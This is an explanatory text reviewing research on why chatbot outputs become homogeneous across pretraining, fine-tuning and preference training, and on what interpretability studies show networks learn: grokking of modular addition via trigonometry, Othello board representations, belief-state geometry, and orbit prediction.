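The worry is that models keep giving the same answers when many are acceptable. The largest study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 answers from each model to each request. They sampled at temperature 1 and, at each step, only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

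They compared answers using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 for unrelated texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

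These similarities are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues measured for answers to different requests. Some of this gap is expected, since two answers about time will be more alike than an answer about time and one about phone cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas.

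| Pairs of answers compared | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

So a similarity of 0.7 is almost no evidence that two answers share an idea. Above 0.8 there is still a two- to threefold excess, so the sameness is real but smaller than it first appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors in answers that Jiang's team had given them. The river appeared in 90% of the answers, and weaving, which Jiang's team had described as a second cluster, appeared in only 3%. By this count, the answers were even more concentrated than the original description implied, although there was a long tail of rarer metaphors.

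The 90% figure is too high only if people would choose the river less often. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that matched human writing would use it frequently. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small collection of supposedly human answers but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparisons with human writers

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used better human material, taken from a Reddit forum whose members write stories in response to shared prompts. It compared these with stories by ten models, using human judges and three automatic methods, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. The strongest models in particular converged on a generic story that was close to individual human stories, but the human stories varied much more as a group.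 A reader who saw only one of a model's stories could not notice the lack of variety.

On standard creativity tests, Wenger and Kenett also found that models' answers were substantially more similar to each other than people's answers were, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured (cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, 2026).

Human writers also repeat each other, but less than models do. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which each further essay added less variety to a growing collection, and the decline was steeper for models' essays than for people's. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote first chapters of novels. Adding a short biography of an imaginary author to the prompt lowered the average similarity by more than 0.1. Within a genre,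 the models' chapters were then more diverse than the human ones, since novelists follow the conventions of their genre. Despite this added variety, the models' chapters did not cover the same range of texts as the human novels.

The biographies specify who is writing, as the information about the writer did in the *Hamlet* example. Without them, a request for "a literary novel" leaves the author unspecified, and the model apparently writes like much the same author each time. Other prompts have weaker effects. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoided clichés or came from a startling poet, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that creativity prompts made individual ideas rarer, but different models' ideas stayed within a shared range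 and strongly favoured digital technology.

### When the variety disappears

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers usually turn it into a chatbot by first applying supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same log loss on example answers. They then apply preference training and often reinforcement learning. If pretraining caused the sameness, the base model's outputs should already show it.

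*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked two lines of models trained from the same base model. Think was trained to reason at length, and Instruct to answer directly. During supervised fine-tuning, Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity and Instruct lost 38%, as measured with embeddings and averaged over 15 tasks. Preference training then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had less left. Reinforcement learning restored some variety of meaning to Think's outputs on most tasks.

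Some of this loss is harmless, because variety matters less when a model solves a problem reliably. Fine-tuned Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on a set of school mathematics problems, which it got right 92% of the time, and 54% on geometry problems, which it got right half the time. Variety still matters in stories, and an average over 15 tasks mixes the harmless loss with the rest.

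Log loss rewards a model for covering every outcome in its training data, but if the examples are uniform, a model that fits them well will be uniform too. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore remove a lot of variety. The example answers for Think were probably unusually uniform, because they came from two teacher models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning had no built-in tendency to reduce diversity. Some models were less varied than their target data and others more, and fine-tuning could move them towards the target from either side.

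Preference training also makes the content of different models' outputs more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) examined two training pipelines in which the average distance between models' embeddings fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training, and then only to 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the models' styles became more distinct, as their use of headers and of stock openings and closings diverged.

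### Typicality bias in human ratings

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how preference training could make a model's outputs more typical. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they may choose the more typical of two equally good answers. Training on their choices would then teach the model that typical answers are better.

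To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

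The step from this preference to sameness is short. Preference training of the usual kind looks for the probabilities *q* that give the highest average reward, minus β times the reverse divergence of *q* from the base model's probabilities *p*. The penalty keeps the model close to the base model, and a small β makes it weak. The best solution has a known form:

*q* is proportional to *p* × *e*^(reward/β)

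If the reward is an answer's true quality plus α log *p*, the second part contributes a factor of *p*^(α/β), and the solution becomes

*q* is proportional to *p*^(1 + α/β) × *e*^(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, relative probabilities depend only on the power of *p*. A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power greater than 1, but here the change is in the weights. Suppose a base model gives three equally funny jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β equals α, the first joke's probability rises to 0.66. If β is a tenth of α, it rises to 0.996, and the chatbot almost always tells that joke.

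The evidence for typicality bias is good, but the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better written, and then part of α would be a preference for good writing. The formula also shows that collapse can happen without typicality bias, because a small difference in reward between two answers can become a large difference in probability when β is small. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training, agree less well with people on answers that people consider about equally good. Arbitrary differences in the reward models' scores could therefore also cause collapse.

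### Asking for several answers

If a prompt can bring back the base model's variety, preference training has not erased it. Zhang and colleagues asked chatbots for five answers and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each diversity score below is 1 minus the average similarity, multiplied by 100.

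| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Most of the gain, and nearly nine tenths of it for jokes, came from simply asking for five answers. Also asking for probabilities added some diversity, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this made little difference or even did harm. When GPT-4o was asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8% when the prompt asked only for the answers and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities.

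Much of the variety is still in the trained model's weights. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without further training.

### Training on a model's own output

Later models will train on internet text that increasingly comes from earlier models, so small losses of variety could add up. In the example of "the sky is", only one of the ten texts continued with "falling". Suppose a model trained on them writes ten new texts, and the next model learns only from those. There is a 35% chance that none of the new texts continues with "falling", in which case later models cannot learn it.

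The chance that two texts picked at random have different words is 0.54 at the start. Each round multiplies its expected value by 1 − 1/10, because ten draws rarely match the shares exactly. After ten rounds the expected value is 0.19. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse, and it happens here even though every model fits its data perfectly and samples at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 would make it much faster, raising the share of "blue" from 60% to about 78% in the first round and 94% in the second, even with no sampling error.

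The main objection is that the old data can be kept. If each new model trains on the original ten texts and everything written since, the texts from round *t* make up only 1/(*t* + 1) of the collection. The round then multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(10(*t* + 1)²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that the expected value never drops below 0.50, however many rounds follow. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data as one suspected cause of lost diversity, and cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that proposes accumulating real and synthetic data as a remedy. Accumulation protects against random losses but doesn't correct a bias that every round shares, such as a low temperature or a preference for typical answers, so the quality of the added text still matters.

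### Likelihood, preferences and decoding

No study has varied all the stages on one model and compared each result with human writing, so the evidence allows only a rough estimate of how much each cause contributes to the drift.

Likelihood training is the most probable cause of the errors on ciphers. The wrong answers are those a good model of English would predict, and the effect closely follows how often the tasks appear on the internet. Further training for reasoning reduces the errors but doesn't remove the pattern.

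The sameness of stories and jokes comes mostly from later training. Pretraining penalises stories that are more alike than human ones, because log loss on human text is lowest when a model's outputs vary as much as people's do. The large drops in variety in the Think and Instruct models came after pretraining, partly from training on preferences and partly from applying log loss to uniform examples. But pretraining still determines which answer the model falls back on. The river was the base model's most probable metaphor because it was the one people used most, and the later stages made this common choice nearly universal.

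Decoding seems to contribute least at the settings researchers usually test. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, with a decoding method that protects against nonsense, and 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. D K and Hatzel also found that changing the temperature did not solve the problem. Once training has put nearly all the probability on one answer, sampling at a higher temperature rarely produces another. Decoding matters much more at a temperature close to zero, as in the coin-toss example.

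## Can gradient descent find structure that nobody put in?

Working out what a trained network's weights compute is usually very hard. One of the best-understood cases is a small network that learned a form of addition from less than a third of the possible sums. Its weights compute the answer using sines and cosines, a method nobody built into it.

### Addition on a clock

Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, not 15. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. You can do it by adding the numbers and subtracting 12 if the total is more than 12, or by adding angles. The hour hand moves 30° an hour, so 7 corresponds to 210° and 8 to 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 90°, and at 90° the hand points to 3. Adding angles doesn't require subtracting 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

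In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same task with 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, so that 60 + 80 is 27. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and was tested on the rest. It was a transformer, the design behind current language models, but with a single layer and a little over 200,000 weights, which is more than enough to memorise the training pairs. The input represented each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in it indicated that 8 follows 7 or that the symbols stood for quantities.

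After about 1,400 steps the network gave the right answers for the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of steps. It then rose to nearly 100% at around step 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Power and colleagues discovered it in 2021, and it surprised people because a network normally changes little once its training loss is close to zero.

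A table of counts could not have produced this result, because the test pairs never occur in the training data and the table would have no answers to count for them.

### How the trained network adds

The network also uses angles, but on five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves their hands by 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn.

The first set of weights converts each number into a hand position on each clock, given by the cosine and sine of the hand's angle. As the number increases, the cosine and sine rise and fall in waves whose frequency is the hand's speed.

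The next step combines the two numbers. The network has only cosines and sines to work with, so it can't add the angles directly, but two identities from school trigonometry give the same result. For angles *x* and *y*,

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 7 and 8 on the ordinary clock, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5 and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, or 3 o'clock.

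Finally, the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. If *z* is the angle of a candidate answer, its score on one clock is

cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) = cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*

This is 1 if the candidate is right and less than 1 otherwise. On the ordinary clock, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The cosine and sine of *z* are fixed for each candidate, so the last weights can store them.

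A single clock would be enough in exact arithmetic, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On the first clock, a candidate that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away, which is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The table shows how the other clocks separate such candidates from the right answer when all five clocks are weighted equally.

| Distance from the right answer | Clock 14 | Clock 35 | Clock 41 | Clock 42 | Clock 52 | Total |
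|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong candidate gets a total above 2.59. The network multiplies the scores by large factors before the softmax, so the correct candidate gets a probability close to 1.

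### Removing parts of the method

The first sign of something unusual was how few waves the network used. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the input weights, and only five of those mattered later in the network. A Fourier transform, the standard tool for finding waves, can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves in the weights would prove little by itself.

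Nanda and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the trained network. They replaced parts of it with the formulas above, or removed certain frequencies, and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Formulas in place of 433 of the 512 middle units | 0.00000025 |
| All frequencies except the five removed from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| The five frequencies removed from what the middle units pass on | 5.27 |

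Without the five frequencies, the network does worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing everything except these frequencies lowers the loss, so the rest is mostly noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from run to run.

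Knowing the method also lets researchers see when the network acquired it. Nanda and colleagues took the network at earlier stages of training, removed the five frequencies from its outputs, and measured the loss on the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 this loss kept rising, although the ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly changed. The network was therefore relying more on the waves and less on memorised answers. The memorised part still spoiled its answers to new pairs until it shrank, mostly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, which is why test accuracy improved suddenly even though the network had learned the method gradually.

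### Why the gradient leads there

Test pairs don't affect the gradient, so something in training must favour the general method even when both methods fit the training pairs perfectly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

Training on log loss keeps raising a network's confidence even after it gets every training answer right. More confidence requires higher scores for the right answers, which require larger weights, but the penalty on large weights discourages this. A method that produces high scores with small weights therefore has an advantage, and Varma and colleagues call such a method efficient.

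Suppose that adding *t* to the right answer's score costs 4*t*² in squared weights with a memorised table, but only *g*² for an addition of *g* with the general method. If the table alone provides a score of 10, the cost is 400. Moving one unit of the score to the general method leaves the total at 10 and lowers the cost to 4 × 81 + 1 = 325. Further small moves keep lowering it, until the general method contributes 8 and the table 2, at a cost of 80. So there is a way down from the memorised solution even though the training answers never change. (Here a little of the table survives. If the score rises faster than in proportion to the weights, as it does in a network with several layers, the cheaper method can take over completely.)

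The table fits first because the network learns it faster. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in a simplified model where each method's strength is the product of two weights, much like the two-weight network that barely moved for its first ten steps. In that model, the general method started with smaller weights, so it grew more slowly. They do not know why real networks also learn it more slowly.

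Memorising should require larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, because each pair adds something to store, while the general method covers new pairs without larger weights. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct answers that the general method dominated. To reach a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, and the others did not.

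There should then be a critical training set size below which memorising is more efficient than the general method. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if training continued on too few pairs. They trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfect and then continued on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero. The subset contained only pairs the network had already learned, so new facts were not overwriting old knowledge. The critical size was also the same for different strengths of the penalty, as they had predicted. Near that size, the two methods should be about equally efficient, and at least 6 of 200 runs did end with intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%.

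The explanation fits the earlier experiments fairly well. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay in generalisation when they trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and no generalisation within 40,000 steps when they trained on 10% or 20%. When they trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 53, which is only about 840 pairs, the network generalised only after they made the penalty five times as strong. They suspect that the original penalty on such a small memorised table is too low to remove it. But if the critical size doesn't depend on the penalty, the stronger penalty may only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

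Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, so it is not the whole explanation, although Nanda and colleagues' networks needed either weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference, perhaps related to the preference for large regions of weights discussed earlier. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can produce or eliminate the delay in grokking by changing the size of the starting weights.

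### Why waves?

Efficiency explains why a general method wins, but not why that method uses waves. The data partly explain the waves. If one number goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1, their sum stays the same, even when a number wraps round the clock. Angles have the same property, so the regularity that the waves exploit was already in the addition table, although nobody gave it to the network explicitly.

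The architecture affects how heavily a network relies on a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained a transformer and two simpler networks on addition modulo 97. Five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of the transformer's number representations, while the simpler networks had about 75% in their strongest frequencies. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes a simple network that used all the intermediate frequencies and a transformer that used only a few, determined by its random initialisation. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating diffusion model learned to add numbers shown as pictures by combining waves through the same identities.

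*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that small downhill steps need not find waves just because waves are a good solution, and says that earlier work had not fully answered this question. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a lottery, which would explain why each run ends with different frequencies.

This case is very clear evidence against the claim that networks only find central tendencies, but its conditions are also very favourable. The task has an exact rule, all 113 symbols appear in training, and the training set covers a large share of all cases. Nobody has analysed a large language model this thoroughly.

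### Decoding and intervention

For more complicated networks, researchers usually rely on two partial tests. In decoding, they check whether they can recover some property from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. They usually do this by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict the property. In intervention, they change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

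Decoding alone is weak evidence, because the network may carry information that it doesn't use. A powerful probe may also compute the property on its own. If the activations contained only a list of moves in a game, a large enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both tests on a transformer trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times. The network learned only to predict the next move from lists of the squares played in 20 million games of random legal moves, and it never saw the board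 or the rules.

On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

### What the Othello network represents

A probe with one hidden layer predicted whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

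Whether the representation looked linear depended on how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, belonging to the player about to move, or belonging to the opponent. Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75% when the labels were black, white and empty. Labelling squares "mine" and "yours" suits the task because both players then follow the same rule. The first probes had needed their middle layer to account for whose turn it was.

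The interventions show that the network uses this information. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output for one disc switched to a different colour. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the wrong and missing moves. They found 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For positions that could never occur in a real game, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Memorised sequences could not explain this, because no sequence of moves leads to those positions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got 0.10 errors simply by adding a fixed direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

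So the network has a world model in the sense of an internal board that affects its predictions. The forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that the network updates this board using many separate rules, each for a small part of it. One rule might be that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the discs on B4 and C4 probably now belong to that player. The next row would need its own version of the rule, whereas a person would state one rule for the whole board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a more compact method, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

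One reader replied that local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. A transformer with eight layers can't go through a game move by move and flip the discs each time, as a program could, because it can't repeat a step 60 times. It has to work out the board from all the moves in parallel. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the model also represents which discs have just changed colour, and that intervening on this information affects its moves.

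They also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few empty squares remain, most may be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. But interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network apparently combines several mechanisms.

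The board was implicit in the data, because the legal moves depend on it. A network doesn't need to be deep to represent it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a network with one layer. The architecture probably explains the local rules better than the data do, since the data follow a single rule that applies everywhere. We cannot tell from the network's accuracy on ordinary games whether it learned that single rule or a good set of local ones. The same problem comes up again with planetary orbits.

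### The geometry of belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. Often, though, the process behind the data is hidden, and even a perfect observer can only assign probabilities to its possible states. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues examined whether transformers represent those probabilities.

A machine with three hidden states illustrates the idea. In state A it prints "a" 80% of the time and "b" or "c" 10% of the time each, and states B and C favour their own letters in the same way. After each letter it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. An observer who knows all this, but not the starting state, first gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is "a", the observer uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of A to 0.8. The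 machine may then move, so the probabilities of its state when it prints the second letter are 0.73 for A and 0.135 each for B and C. If the second letter is "b", the same two steps give 0.37 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.11 for C.

These three probabilities are the belief state, and they contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. After "b" and then "a", the belief state would be 0.52, 0.37 and 0.11. Counting the letters would therefore lose information, because "ab" and "ba" have the same counts but different belief states.

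Each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each letter moves all the points in the triangle into a smaller region, and the next letter moves them into a smaller one still. For some machines, the belief states after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from a machine of this kind. They then looked for a linear map from its activations to the triangle, and the mapped points closely matched the predicted fractal. Nobody had given the network the hidden states, the probabilities or Bayes' rule.

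The researchers had built the machine, so the structure was in the data by design. The probe is unlikely to have created the pattern, because a linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but can't add copies within copies. The result may be almost unavoidable, because in the example above the probability of the next letter being "a" is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability of state A, so a network that predicts the next letter well must have the belief state in some form. However, Shai and colleagues also report that the activations contain information about the future beyond the next symbol that the network learned to predict.

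This evidence comes from decoding. The fractal was more accurate when the loss was lower, which suggests that the network uses it, but both could simply improve with training. Settling the question would require moving the activations from one belief state to another and checking that the predictions change to match. The later paper *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) gives the architecture a larger role. It traces patterns inside the network to the way attention processes earlier symbols in parallel, which only approximates applying Bayes' rule step by step. As with Othello, the architecture limits how the network can compute what the data require it to represent.

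### Mechanisms inside language models

All these networks were small and learned one artificial task. There is evidence of similar structure in language models, although arithmetic is only a tiny part of the text they learn from and they might have just memorised sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with between six and eight billion weights represent whole numbers on a helix, a shape that combines several circles with a straight line. Position along the line corresponds to the number's size, and position on one of the circles, which repeats every ten numbers, corresponds to its last digit. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the circles, much as the small network did.

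To test this, the researchers replaced the activations for a number with those that the fitted helix predicts, and the model kept much of its ability to add. The helix therefore contains information that the model uses. Since the researchers chose which shape to fit, it matters how the helix compares with other shapes of similar complexity, and it did better than those they tried. The evidence that the models combine the positions by exactly the clock method is less complete than for the small network, where the formulas could replace most of the units. The circle of ten presumably comes from the data, because people write numbers in decimal.

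In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. A line should break when the next word no longer fits, so the prediction depends on how many characters the line already contains. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute this count. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the count along a curve in its activation space, with nearby counts close together. Some attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width and estimate how much room is left.

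When the researchers altered the count, the model's predictions of line breaks changed. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting when inserted into a text, an effect they compare to visual illusions. A table of common line endings would probably not fail in this way. Predicting the line breaks in the training text required counting, but the count could have taken many forms. The curve seems to be a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring counts distinguishable.

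Both studies involve tasks with known correct answers, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Nobody can write down the correct internal structure for a legal argument or a novel, so in those cases it is much harder to tell whether a model has a general method or many local rules.

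## When does accurate prediction miss the mechanism behind the data?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which gave very good predictions of where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet, and his laws also covered questions that the ellipses did not. Someone who only asks where Mars will be next month can't tell which theory produced the answer. They would have to ask something else, such as how strong the force on Mars is.

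Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, put this kind of question to a neural network.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict each next position from the earlier ones. Because transformers usually work with tokens, they divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The simulated region was 100 times as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun, so each bin was about two million kilometres wide.

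The network's predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. A high *R*² is slightly easier to get here because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position is already a good guess. But the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's error one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

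To find out what produced these predictions, the researchers tested the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. A hundred examples never determine the answer to the next case, so a learner has to extrapolate, and how it does so depends on what it treats as similar. In Newtonian mechanics, two moments are similar if their states (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) are similar.

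Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Each dataset used a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state as the right answer. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. If the network had organised orbits by their state, each copy would have given nearly the same answer for two moments with nearly the same state. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones. Their reference for the right pattern was a predictor that received the true state.

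### Five formulas for gravity

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems and then had it predict the strength in 1,000 others. They took five random samples of these predictions and, on each, ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

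| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 leave out the distance and vary by less than a factor of two, whatever the masses. In the simulation, the inverse-square term alone makes the force almost 20,000 times stronger for the smallest orbits than for the largest.

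Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That probably infers too much from the formulas. All five samples came from the same set of predictions, so more likely the predictions follow no simple formula and the search returned a different poor fit each time. The search can find a law when there is one, since it returned Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

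The comparison with that predictor is not quite fair. A planet's orbit doesn't depend on its own mass, so no learner could work out *m*₁ from the positions. To help, Vafa and colleagues included the correct force at two moments of each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths around their common centre do reveal both masses. They recovered the formula *m*₁/*e*^*r* from this network. This force at least falls with distance, but it falls by a factor of 22,000 between distances of 10 and 20, instead of 4.

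In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's path and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training text must have included Newton's law many times. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the models also had to guess what the numbers measured.

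### Enough of the board to find the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so they labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, trained copies of the transformer on 100 labelled games, and checked whether sequences leading to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, practically the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for giving different answers to different boards, while the untrained one scored 0.84.

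By this measure, learning to predict moves had not given the network a tendency to base its answers on the board. But this is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments, in which changing the network's internal board changed its moves, and with another result in the same paper. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer got 96% right and the untrained one 75%. The network's information about the board therefore helped with a natural question, even if it did not guide the answers when the labels were arbitrary and few.

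The network's errors help to explain this. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another network to draw the whole board, it often drew discs in the wrong colour, but the resulting board still had exactly the right legal moves. The loss on a move depends only on which moves are legal at that point, so confusing boards that allow the same moves does not increase the loss on that move.

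### From tokens to ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. They first suspected the 7,000 bins. A transformer gives each token its own embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,001 and 3,002 are neighbours in space, but nothing in their initial embeddings reflects this.

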